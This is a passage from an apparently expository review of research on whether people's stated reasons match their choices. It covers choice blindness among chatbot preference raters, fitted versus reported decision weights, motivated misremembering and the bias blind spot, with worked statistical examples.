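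One pair of answers was about why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A rater chose the answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer stating that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the rater praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

That example is striking but not typical. Wu used language models to sort the 200 justifications by what they referred to, then checked the results by hand.

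| What the rater wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Accepted: gave reasons that fit the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| Recalled: gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Generic: too vague to fit either answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 accepted cases, less than a quarter of the 182 unreported swaps, look like clear confabulation. The 69 raters' notes in the recalled group are much harder to describe as blindness. One rater praised the detail about "what Columbus wanted to do", which was in the chosen answer but not in the one on the page. That rater may have noticed the swap and ignored it, or may have barely looked at the new page and written a reason they already had in mind. Either way, they remembered something about the answer they had picked. The generic notes, such as "Good response. I like it",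 give no evidence of what the rater remembered.

Wu draws a much bigger conclusion, that choice blindness threatens the labels used to train chatbots, and argues that raters who fail to object "produce the same corrupted training signal" whether or not they noticed the swap. But the answers were swapped after the rater had chosen, when the preference label already recorded that choice correctly. A failure to object could let a wrong label into a dataset only if something else, such as a software fault, had reversed the label first and the developers were relying on raters to catch it. A detection rate of 9% would be alarming in that situation, but nobody swaps the answers in ordinary data collection.

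In a separate experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing randomly selected labels in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and training two models, one larger than the other, on the altered data. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at about 33%. With 10% of the labels wrong, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

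This is useful, but Wu's argument depends on a link between the two experiments that is missing. The second starts from a given percentage of wrong labels, and the first doesn't measure what that percentage is in practice, though it certainly isn't 91%. Wu also notes that the raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. That is a better reason to worry about unstable labels, but it reflects disagreement between different people and is unrelated to the swaps. A more direct test would give the same raters the same pairs again and check whether those who had defended a swapped answer now chose it. Wu lists retesting as future work.

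Choice blindness is a bigger problem for raters' written justifications than for their labels. Wu found that when people did not report a swap, they spent about as long explaining the choice they had not made as they did explaining their real choices, and wrote about as much. A developer who asks for written reasons to check that raters choose carefully would therefore have accepted nearly all of the explanations for unreported swaps.

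### Not noticing, noticing silently and changing one's mind

All these experimenters counted what people reported, but someone who says nothing may still have noticed the switch. Moore and Haggard suggested in 2006 that participants might suspect a mismatch but not want to tell the experimenter. It is also possible that a person who found the choice difficult sees the other option, decides that it is just as good, and accepts it.

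The difference affects whether the explanation is a confabulation. Someone who believes they chose the picture in front of them and invents a reason for it is confabulating. Someone who knows it is the wrong picture but plays along is not, and someone who has changed their mind may be accurately describing what they like about the picture now.

The share of swaps that people report varies enormously between experiments, which already suggests that the setting has a lot to do with it.

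| Study | What people chose | Swaps reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Chatbot answers, online | 9% |
| Original face experiment, 2005 | Faces on cards | 13% |
| Taya and colleagues | Faces on a computer | 17% |
| Hall and colleagues | Political opinions on paper, Sweden | 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues | Political opinions on paper, Argentina | 40% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral opinions on paper | 41% |
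| Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* | Photographs on a computer | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces on a computer | 60% |

The last two rows come from the most serious challenge to choice blindness so far. In their first experiment, Grassi and colleagues asked 41 people which of two colour photographs was more beautiful. Each person made 30 choices. After eight of them, the computer displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds before the participant had to explain the choice. At the end, the researchers told participants that some photographs had been swapped and asked them to mark the pairs they thought were affected on a sheet showing all 30. Participants identified 115 (83%) of the 138 swaps they hadn't reported at the time, and rarely marked a pair that hadn't been swapped.

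Ten people had said nothing about any of the eight swaps and would have looked completely choice-blind in an ordinary experiment, but they correctly marked an average of 6.7 of them. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for them anyway. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained why they had chosen the picture. Most of those who reported only some swaps said they had at first suspected that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had gone wrong.

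The result for faces was much weaker. In a second experiment, 23 people who saw black-and-white portraits later picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't reported (29%). But they also failed to pick out 47% of the swaps they *had* reported, and so had noticed. The later test therefore misses many swaps that people noticed, at least when the pictures are hard to remember.

A rough correction is possible. People marked 53% of the face swaps they had openly reported, and wrongly marked about 9% of the pairs with no swap. Suppose that they would also mark 53% of the swaps they had noticed silently, and 9% of those they had missed. If a share *p* of the unreported swaps had been noticed, then:

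0.53*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*) = 0.29

This gives a *p* of just under half for the faces, and the same calculation gives about 96% for the photographs. On these assumptions, people silently noticed about half of the unreported face swaps and nearly all of the unreported photograph swaps.

Both figures could be too high, because people knew about the trick by the time they saw the sheet. Someone who remembered talking about a picture of a lighthouse, but preferred the other picture in the pair, could infer a swap they hadn't noticed earlier. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences may have affected the answers. They can't fully explain the figures, because 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment, and about half of those in the face experiment, mentioned the changed pictures before anyone told them about the swaps.

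The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen when something surprises them. Pupils widened more in response to swapped pictures than to the ones people had chosen, whether or not they reported the swap. With faces, this happened even for swaps that people neither reported nor marked later. Grassi and colleagues take the widening as a sign that people had noticed. But a brain can presumably register something odd without the person being aware of it, and researchers in an earlier eye-tracking study interpreted a similar result as mental effort without awareness. The pupil measurements show that the swaps had some effect on people who said nothing, but people's reports and memories are better evidence that they knew.

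The Argentine data are ambiguous in the same way. In the online experiment, Rieznik and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer and then whether they wanted to change it. When people left an altered answer alone, their average confidence was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers that expressed a similar level of agreement. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection". But they counted anyone who didn't ask to change an altered answer as unaware of the alteration, which would include someone who noticed that the answer looked wrong but didn't bother to fix it.

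There is also some evidence that people change their minds, or never had much of a preference. In both of Grassi's experiments, participants were less likely to report a swap if they had felt unsure about their choice. When choosing between faces, they were also less likely to report one if the two women were similarly attractive. One person who kept quiet about a swap explained that the choice had been "a 50:50 decision".

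These results don't prove that participants in the 2005 experiment silently noticed the swaps. Grassi's participants reported more than half of the swaps out loud, compared with 13% in the original experiment, so the situations clearly differed. People can easily blame a computer for displaying the wrong picture. When a person hands them a card, the obvious explanation is that they have misremembered, and they may come to believe that they chose the face on it. Johansson's team also said that many participants were "utterly surprised" when they learned about the trick. In Singapore, however, 12 of Taya's 32 participants reported a swap at the time, and another 12 mentioned it when asked about problems afterwards. The safest conclusion is that choice blindness is real but the usual figures overstate it, probably by a lot in computer experiments.

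Wu's results should be discounted in the same way, because nine of the raters who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. The raters were paid online workers, who may have had little to gain from telling the person paying them that the website was broken.

### What this implies about reasons for real choices

Moore and Haggard found the similarity between the two sets of explanations "particularly telling" because it suggests that people may justify their real choices in the same way as choices they never made. The argument is that people make up reasons for swapped choices, and their reasons for real choices look the same, so they probably make those up too.

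But, as with the matching answers of actors and observers, two explanations can look the same and have different origins. Suppose someone secretly changes an entry in your diary, and you confidently tell a friend that you were at the dentist last Tuesday. Your false answer will sound just like your true ones. It shows that you rely on your diary, but not that you have no memory of your other appointments. Similarly, the swaps show that the option in front of people can shape their explanations, but they don't rule out other influences. Wu's recalled group is direct evidence that something else often shapes them, since those raters gave reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen even though they were looking at the other one.

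The wording of an explanation is also a poor guide to where it came from. Johansson and colleagues mention that software trained to distinguish lies from truth using similar verbal cues is right only about 60–65% of the time, even though liars know they are lying. If even lying is this hard to detect from people's words, then failing to detect a subtler difference is weak evidence that none exists.

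Johansson's team was more careful than some of the people who cite them. They replied to Moore and Haggard that their results suggest only that explanations of some decisions may sometimes be confabulated, and that the method itself is "neutral" on whether explanations of real choices are too. They would have preferred to find clear differences between explanations of real and swapped choices, because then they could have used the swapped choices to learn what confabulation looks like.

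In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues argued from guided interviews that people remember more about how they chose than these experiments reveal, but need effort and help to recall it. Yet going back over a decision in detail may only help people remember *which* option they picked, and so catch the swap, without helping them find out *why* they picked it. Similarly, Moore and Haggard think that people usually know what they have done, but work out their reasons much as they would explain any other event.

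Choice blindness shows that people can give a sincere, fluent and specific explanation of a choice they didn't make. This matters to anyone who collects stated reasons, because sincerity, fluency and specificity are therefore not good evidence that an explanation of a real choice is correct. It doesn't follow that people invent their reasons for real choices.

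## Stated importance compared with measured decision weights

People can explain choices they didn't make, but this doesn't show how accurately they explain choices they did make. Researchers can test that accuracy by estimating a person's decision weights from many choices and comparing them with how important the person says each factor was.

### Recovering weights from choices

Suppose Maya is looking for a flat. A researcher describes each flat by its size, quietness and kitchen, and scores each attribute from 0 (the worst on offer) to 1 (the best). The simplest model multiplies each score by Maya's decision weight for that attribute and adds up the results to get the flat's value, V. The chance that she picks flat A over flat B depends on the gap between their values:

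P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−t(V_A − V_B))

This is the formula developers use for preference labels, with an added number, t, that measures how consistently Maya picks the flat she values more. If t is 0, she chooses at random.

Suppose flat A scores 0.9 for size, 0.3 for quietness and 0.5 for its kitchen, while flat B scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The researcher's first guess is that Maya gives size a weight of 0.8, quietness 0.4 and the kitchen 0, and the second is that she gives all three a weight of 0.4. With t set at 5, she has a 73% chance of picking A under the first guess and a 31% chance under the second. If she picks A, that choice is about 2.4 times as likely under the first guess as under the second. This is weak evidence, but if she chose the same way in ten such pairs, her choices would be more than 5,000 times as likely under the first guess. A computer can compare a huge number of possible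 weights in this way.

The researcher then asks Maya how much each attribute mattered to her.

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Quietness | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Kitchen | 0.0 | 0.2 |

To compute the correlation, subtract the average from each column (0.4 for the fitted weights and 0.5 for the reported ones). This leaves 0.4, 0 and −0.4 in the first column, and 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 in the second. Multiplying across the rows and adding gives 0.16. The squares in the two columns add up to 0.32 and 0.14, so:

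r = 0.16 / √(0.32 × 0.14) = 0.76

Maya scored as high as 0.76 even though she ranked quietness above size, which counted for twice as much, and named the kitchen, which had no effect. A correlation also ignores the overall level of the answers, so her score would have been the same if she had rated everything 0.2 higher.

### Homes, films and paid observers

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran this kind of test in five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three of the studies, each person chose 100 times between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two used imaginary rental homes. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they picked. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it later.

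Morris and colleagues didn't assume that everyone adds up weighted scores as Maya does. They also tested for three shortcuts:

- going by a single attribute and ignoring the rest
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all
- noticing only which option is better on each attribute, and not by how much

Some of these can be combined, which makes six possible methods, including fully weighing everything. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full method.

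| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between fitted and reported weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Participants who named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes, and 15% of those choosing films, relied on a single attribute. The test is easy for these people. Someone who chooses on size alone and says so gets a correlation of 1, while someone who chooses on size but names another attribute gets about −0.13. Leaving these people out lowers the average correlations only slightly, so their inclusion doesn't explain the high averages. It has a larger effect on another of the team's measures, which pools everyone's weights into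 one regression, cutting the standardised link between fitted and reported weights from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first study of homes.

People might also score well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the average correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, but 0.42 for films. So people choosing films had a much vaguer idea of the relative importance of their main criteria.

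Participants were less accurate about their method than about their weights. The 35% to 47% who identified their method correctly were well above the one in six expected from guessing, but most people still got some part of it wrong. Some of these apparent errors may come from the model, although it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of simulated choosers.

Morris and colleagues also scored the weights rather forgivingly. They asked people to rate every attribute, tick the ones they had cared about, and name the one they had used most, then relied mainly on whichever answer suited the decision method that the person's choices revealed. Someone who chose on size alone could therefore get a nearly perfect score for naming size as the main attribute, even if she also claimed to have weighed five others. Morris and colleagues report similar results when they combined the answers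 in other ways, but a person can still know which attribute mattered most and be wrong about having traded it off against others.

In the other two studies, each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant and then reported that person's weights and method. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy and the choosers had not, but the choosers still reported both weights and method more accurately. This result counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view, especially since these observers had far more information than the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's research.

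The choosers may still have relied on past experience of their own tastes rather than on introspection. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to fully explain their accuracy, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and race. The second check is fairly weak, since two people of the same age and race can feel very differently about small rooms. But for anyone who wants to use stated reasons, their accuracy matters more than how people came by the knowledge.

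Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who underestimated the correlation, predicting 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, the highest prediction. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32. The decision scientists also predicted that 36% of people would describe their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

Individual accuracy varied widely around the average, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the team's measures predicted who would do well, including questionnaires about how much insight people felt they had. Some of the spread must be noise, because each person's score is based on only nine pairs of numbers. For a correlation of 0.57 from nine pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.90.

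### Why earlier studies found poor self-insight

Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, says it is widely accepted that people have poor insight into their own judgments, and cites Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review among others. In a typical study, people judged a long series of cases, then divided 100 points among the pieces of information, or *cues*, according to how much they thought each had counted. Researchers compared these points with weights from a regression and found that the two matched poorly. People also claimed to have used more cues than the regression detected.

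Morris and colleagues blame much of this on the assumption that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Suppose Maya notices only which flat is quieter, so that a slight difference counts as much as a huge one. A model in which her response depends on the size of the difference will misrepresent her choices, and her accurate report will look wrong. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* had reported something similar in 1979. When people's own account of their policy was essentially a weighted sum, it produced much the same judgments as the regression.

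The way people have to describe their policy can also produce a mismatch. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two reconstructions of the policy, one from the person's judgments and one from the person's description, so a mismatch may come from a failure in either one. For example, someone who would accept a small house only if it had a big garden can't express that by dividing 100 points among attributes.

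Reilly and Doherty avoided this problem by asking students to recognise their own policy among those of other people. In their 1989 study, 7 of 11 managed it, which they called "an astonishing degree of insight". In their 1992 study, 35 of 77 did. They suggested that people may have insight they can't put into numbers, or that researchers don't know how to measure.

Beckstead found a flaw in the recognition test. Reilly and Doherty had displayed a weight as zero whenever it failed a significance test, and most of the students said they had looked for the zeros. But a cue can fail such a test because there are too few judgments to detect its effect. In data on 26 psychiatrists' prescriptions, the average number of symptoms counted as used was 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0, depending on how strict the test was. With a more lenient test, the students would have seen fewer zeros and might have found their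 policies harder to spot. Even so, the zeros came from each student's own judgments, so students who recognised their policies by the zeros must have known something about which cues had counted least.

The significance tests also help explain why people seemed to overstate how many cues they used. A student might correctly say that a cue had mattered a little, but the regression might have too little data to confirm it. The researcher would then have wrongly recorded the student's report as a misstatement.

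It's hard to tell how much each of these problems contributes to the gap between the old results and the new ones, because Morris and colleagues changed several things at once. They allowed for shortcuts, tested larger and more varied samples, and asked for the weights in more than one format.

### How well a perfect reporter would score

*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) used far fewer choices. In its Knowledge of Weights method, people choose 14 times among three options that vary on six attributes, then say what percentage of the decision each attribute accounted for. Fourteen choices are too few to estimate one person's weights precisely, so the model also uses data from the other participants. When 239 people chose between homes on two days, the average correlation between fitted and stated weights was 0.54 on the first day and 0.53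 on the second.

Those figures are much lower than 0.80, but they measure something different. Morris and colleagues tested whether the attributes each person rated highly were the ones with the largest fitted weights for that person. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who said it mattered most to them were the people it influenced most. Suppose every buyer cares a great deal about price and hardly at all about the kitchen, and says so. Each would score close to 1 on the first measure, but the correlation on the second could be near zero, because the buyers barely differ and most of the variation between them is noise.

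The choice of statistic affects the result even within a single study. Cash and Oppenheimer had earlier reported correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 for the same experiment on homes, in *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice*. The later figures are lower because they correct for the requirement that percentages add up to 100, which means that raising one weight lowers another.

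Noise in the fitted weights also limits how high anyone can score. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights. Even with this perfect self-knowledge, the simulated people scored only 0.59 to 0.65. Real people choosing between homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners scored 0.48 to 0.51, roughly four fifths as high. Judging them against a score of 1 would seriously underestimate how well they know their own weights.

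Predicting choices is a more practical test. Weights fitted to the first day's choices predicted 83.6% of the second day's, and the weights people stated on the first day predicted 81.5%. Random guessing would get a third right. The predictions from stated weights also relied on people's choices, which the researchers used to work out which values of each attribute people preferred. But for finding out how much each attribute counts, asking people was nearly as useful as analysing their choices from the day before.

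Self-knowledge was worse for pop songs, where the average correlation was 0.39. Participants chose between three songs based on descriptions, then listened to them. Those whose stated weights matched their choices more closely were not significantly more likely to have picked their favourite. When they picked a different song, they tended to lose less enjoyment, though the correlation was weak (0.22).

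*Worth the Weight* gave the homes version of the task to 436 people and to several language models. The weights ChatGPT-4o reported matched its choices less closely than people's weights matched theirs, but three more advanced models did as well as people or better. A close match therefore doesn't by itself show how the chooser arrived at the answer.

### When people would like to have chosen differently

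Few people are ashamed of wanting a big kitchen. They may be less candid, even with themselves, about how much they care for others. Carlson, Yu and Crockett, in *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, tested this with a single decision weight. People made 52 choices between money for themselves (s) and money for a charity (c), and the researchers estimated the weight α in this formula:

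ΔV = s − αc

If α is 0.5, a person values $4 for the Red Cross as much as $2 for themselves, and so would rather keep $3. The same people also made 52 choices between two kinds of gift card, which didn't involve generosity. For both the charity and gift card choices, their reports of how much they had wanted each reward correlated with the estimates at between 0.83 and 0.90. Some of them gave reports before making any choices, and these were about as accurate, so those people can't simply have inferred their motives from what they had just done.

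*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* reports five larger experiments of this kind, with 2,191 people. Again, people's reports of their motives tracked their choices closely and were more accurate than observers' guesses. When the researchers shifted people's preferences during the experiment, the reports shifted too. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to distort their reports of how much they had wanted to help others.

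Memory can be distorted in the same way. In five experiments with 3,190 people, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues found that participants tended to remember being more generous than they had been, even when accurate recall earned them money (*Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, 2020). This happened mainly among people who had broken their own standards of fairness, whether high or low. It disappeared when people no longer felt responsible for being unfair.

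These biases are compatible with the high correlations. If everyone overstated α by 0.2, reported and fitted weights would still correlate perfectly. Reports like these can therefore show which people are more generous while overstating how generous they are.

### Correlated attributes and the range on offer

Fitted weights can also be unreliable when attributes vary together. If large flats always have good kitchens, a weight of 0.8 on size and 0 on the kitchen predicts the same choices as 0.4 on each, so no amount of choice data can show which is right. In practice the overlap is usually partial, and the weights can be estimated, but less precisely. If the other attributes predict 90% of the variation in flat size, the uncertainty in the weight on size is about three times what it would be with no overlap.

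*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* notes that statistical measures of importance often disagree when cues overlap. It recommends the plain regression weight, which is the expected change in the overall rating when one cue changes by one unit. This weight can still be imprecise when cues overlap. Overlap may be one reason for the lower scores with films, since a film with a good plot probably tends to have good dialogue too.

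"Importance" also depends on which options people see. In Cash and Oppenheimer's method, an attribute's weight is the gap in value between its best and worst levels, as a share of all such gaps:

weight of attribute j = 100 × (max U_j − min U_j) / Σ (max U_i − min U_i)

Here U is the value a person puts on each level of an attribute. Suppose every extra ten minutes of commuting lowers a flat's value to Maya by 1 unit, while the gap between the best and worst flats is 3 units for size and 2 for the kitchen. If commutes range from 10 to 60 minutes, commuting has a gap of 5 units and a weight of 50%. If the researcher shows her only flats with commutes of 10 to 20 minutes, the gap is 1 unit and the weight falls to 17%, although her tastes haven't changed. Morris and colleagues also scaled each attribute to the range on offer, so their weights would shift in the same way.

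Maya may be right that commuting matters most to her and still seem wrong about what drives her choices. The same could be true of the Moon rater, because even someone who cares most about accuracy can't use it to choose between two accurate answers.

### When the researcher lists the attributes

All the studies of homes and films presented each option as a short list of attributes and later asked people to rate attributes from the same list. The ratings could not reveal many of the errors that Nisbett and Wilson found, because the lists left out influences like the position of the stockings. If a home's position on the screen had swayed someone, the questions about weights would not have shown it.

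Newell and Shanks distinguish between failing to notice a cue and misjudging how one uses it. For example, a diner may not notice where a dish appears on the menu, or a doctor may see every feature of a mammogram but be mistaken about how those features affect the diagnosis. Morris and colleagues showed people every attribute in a table, so they mainly tested for the second kind of mistake, in conditions where even Nisbett and Wilson might have expected people to do well.

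Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an influence when nobody has spelled it out, and that a long series of low-stakes choices may encourage them to use simple rules that are easy to report. They suggest adding subtle visual cues known to affect such choices and checking whether people can say how their choices changed.

Before showing participants any scales or checklists, the researchers also asked them to describe in their own words how they had chosen. Those descriptions are much closer to what a rater writes in a comment box than a set of nine ratings is, but the 2025 paper doesn't analyse them.

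## Why people trust their own reasons: the introspection illusion and the bias blind spot

The people choosing homes and films could see every attribute and had little reason to deny caring about any of them. It is harder to say whether you have been biased. A rater swayed by length may not notice it, or may not want to admit it.

Most people say they are less prone to bias than others, a pattern psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. The pattern doesn't prove that any particular person is wrong, since some people really are less biased than average. The *introspection illusion* is a proposed cause. Pronin (2009), in *The Introspection Illusion*, argues that people judge their own bias mainly by searching their thoughts for biased motives, but judge other people's bias by what they do. Many biases leave no conscious trace, so people find nothing and take this as evidence that they were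 objective. On this account, the Moon rater remembers thinking about accuracy but not about length, and concludes that length made no difference.

The blind spot could also exist without the illusion. People might call themselves unbiased simply because they like to think well of themselves.

### Surveys and a rigged test

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.3 on average and the average American's at 6.8. Stanford students might justifiably think they reason better than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap in this group was 0.8 points, down from 1.4, and was statistically significant for only four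 of the eight biases.

The second group also rated themselves on three weaknesses that people easily notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long work will take. They rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, though the difference could have been due to chance. Pronin and colleagues took this as a sign that people mainly deny biases they can't observe.

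A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport seemed to support this. Travellers claimed to be less susceptible than others to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, but not to easily noticed ones. However, the hard-to-notice biases were also mostly the embarrassing ones. The size of the blind spot correlated more strongly with how badly a bias reflects on someone (0.70) than with how hard it is to notice (0.42), so self-flattery explains the results at least as well.

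In a further study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. After reading that 70–80% of people do this, only 19 of the 79 thought an objective measure would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. The other 60 thought their ratings were accurate or too modest. If half the students were truly above average, at most 46 of the 60 who denied being biased could have been right, so the results show only that at least 14 of them were wrong.

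Pronin and colleagues also gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence, and randomly told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the higher score thought the test more valid. Students in these pairs thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (4.3 on a seven-point scale) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.6). Most of the difference came from the successful students, who rated their partner's bias at 5.0 and their own at 3.7. Their partners may in fact have been more biased, because the students who had "failed" rejected the test more firmly than the successful ones endorsed it.

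### Changing what people see when they look inward

Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, looked more directly at the evidence people use. This time they told all the test-takers that they had done badly and recorded them thinking aloud about whether the test was valid. The test-takers then rated its validity and said how far their score had biased that rating. Observers saw each person's score and validity rating, and half the observers also heard the recording.

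Observers saw more bias in test-takers who judged the test more harshly (a correlation of 0.48). The test-takers' ratings of their own bias were only weakly related to how harsh they had been (0.17), but with 27 test-takers, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5.

Hearing the recordings didn't change how much bias observers saw, although most believed the recordings were genuine. Pronin concludes that people not only have more access to their own thoughts but also value them more than other people's. But the observers may have been sensible to discount the recordings. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers voiced any awareness that they might be biased, and someone with an unconscious bias would sound as innocent as someone with none. The test-takers didn't treat their own innocent thoughts with the same suspicion, although they could have.

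In another of Pronin and Kugler's experiments, some students read an article about hidden influences on behaviour and how introspection fails to reveal them, while others read an unrelated article. In what they thought was a separate study, they all then compared their own susceptibility to bias with their classmates'. Only the students who had read the unrelated article showed the usual blind spot. This suggests that faith in introspection contributes to the blind spot, though the article on introspection may have worked just by telling readers that hidden influences affect everyone. The experiment also doesn't show that those readers got better at recognising which of their judgments were biased.

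Pronin describes a test in which researchers changed how people interpreted their own feelings. Students at a selective American university read about a proposal to deduct 20% from the admissions scores of applicants from the Northeast. The proposal irritated students from the region, who might take their irritation as a sign of bias. The researchers printed everything on purple paper and told some students that the colour had been annoying people. Northeasterners who were told this, and so could blame the paper for their irritation, rated themselves as less biased than other Northeasterners did. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but self-flattery doesn't easily explain it, because both groups had the same motive to deny being biased.

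### Replications and rival explanations

The bias blind spot replicates well. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, ran preregistered replications of the surveys and the better-than-average study with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. The standardised gap between ratings of self and others on biases was 1.00, compared with 0.86 originally. But participants also rated themselves as less prone to procrastination and the other noticeable weaknesses, with a gap of 0.34, where the original researchers had found no reliable difference. The gap was larger for hidden biases, as the introspection illusion predicts, but the illusion doesn't explain why people also claim to procrastinate less than others.

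Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, developed a questionnaire to measure the blind spot across 14 biases. Of 661 Americans, 85% showed a blind spot by a fairly lenient statistical test, and just one person reliably showed the reverse. Scores were stable, correlating at 0.80 when 83 people from an earlier sample retook the questionnaire eight days later. They had little relation to performance on tests of decision-making. But people with larger blind spots took less notice of advice and benefited less from training designed to reduce a different bias.

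Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested three explanations in two experiments with 1,057 people. The first was that people who claim to be less biased than others really are. People with higher cognitive ability did have slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments). But Mandel and colleagues rejected this explanation because, when they measured six biases directly, people who claimed a greater advantage over others were generally no less biased. The exception was the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality influence judgments of other qualities.

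Mandel's study found only slightly more support for the introspection illusion. Pronin and Kugler had found that people said they relied more on introspection than on general behaviour when judging themselves, and the reverse when judging others. Mandel's participants said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though the preference was weaker when they judged themselves. Those who favoured introspection more when judging themselves had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.11).

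That correlation is weaker evidence against the introspection explanation than it looks. If everyone relies on introspection to about the same extent, that reliance could give everyone a blind spot without predicting whose is largest. The test also depended on people's reports of how they had reached a judgment, and the introspection illusion gives us reason to doubt such reports.

Mandel and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the questions themselves produce much of the effect. Participants read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people before they rate the average person, so they have practically been given the answer for other people, but not for themselves. As this explanation predicts, ratings of others varied less than self-ratings, and more of them were above the scale's midpoint (74% versus 50% in the first experiment).

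Neither result is a strong test. Everyone rated the same average respondent but a different self, so self-ratings should vary more whatever the explanation. And if people rate others as more biased, for whatever reason, more of those ratings will fall above the midpoint. A better test would vary only the wording and see whether the gap changed. Pronin's team softened "people" to "some people" between their first two surveys, and the gap shrank, but they also changed the comparison group.

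The introspection illusion remains a partial explanation for the bias blind spot, mainly because when experimenters changed how much people trusted introspection, or how they interpreted their own feelings, people's ratings of their own bias also changed. Self-flattery probably contributes, and the wording of the questions may inflate the gap between how biased people rate themselves and how biased they rate others.

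### People can underrate their bias and still know something about it

Adam Morris, who led the study of homes and films, has also tested whether people notice classic biases. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025), 727 people did a series of tasks that each induced one of 11 biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls estimates towards it. They then reported whether and how each bias had influenced them. Across the tasks, the correlation between their reports and the actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45, and many people were almost perfectly aware of how they had been influenced.

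These correlations are modest: even at 0.45, the reports account for only about a fifth of the variation in actual influence, although noise in measuring each person's bias would lower that figure. Some of the reports' accuracy could also come from general knowledge of which influences are strong, which Nisbett and Wilson thought outsiders share. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are simply blind to their biases.

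But it is compatible with the bias blind spot. Suppose padding an answer makes each of five raters more likely to choose it, and each rater estimates this effect on themselves. The second column gives the actual increase for each rater, in percentage points.

| Rater | Actual influence | Reported influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 0 |
| Chloe | 12 | 2 |
| Dev | 16 | 4 |
| Ella | 20 | 8 |

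The average influence is 12 points, but the raters report an average of only 4. Calculated in the same way as for Maya's flats, the correlation between the two columns is:

r = 32 / √(160 × 40) = 0.4

That is within the range Morris and colleagues found. Suppose all five raters correctly say that length sways the average rater by 12 points. All five then show a blind spot, because each gives a lower figure for themselves. Ana and Ben are right that they are less biased than average, even though Ana overestimates her own bias. Ella is the most biased and thinks she is less biased than average, yet she reports more influence than anyone else.

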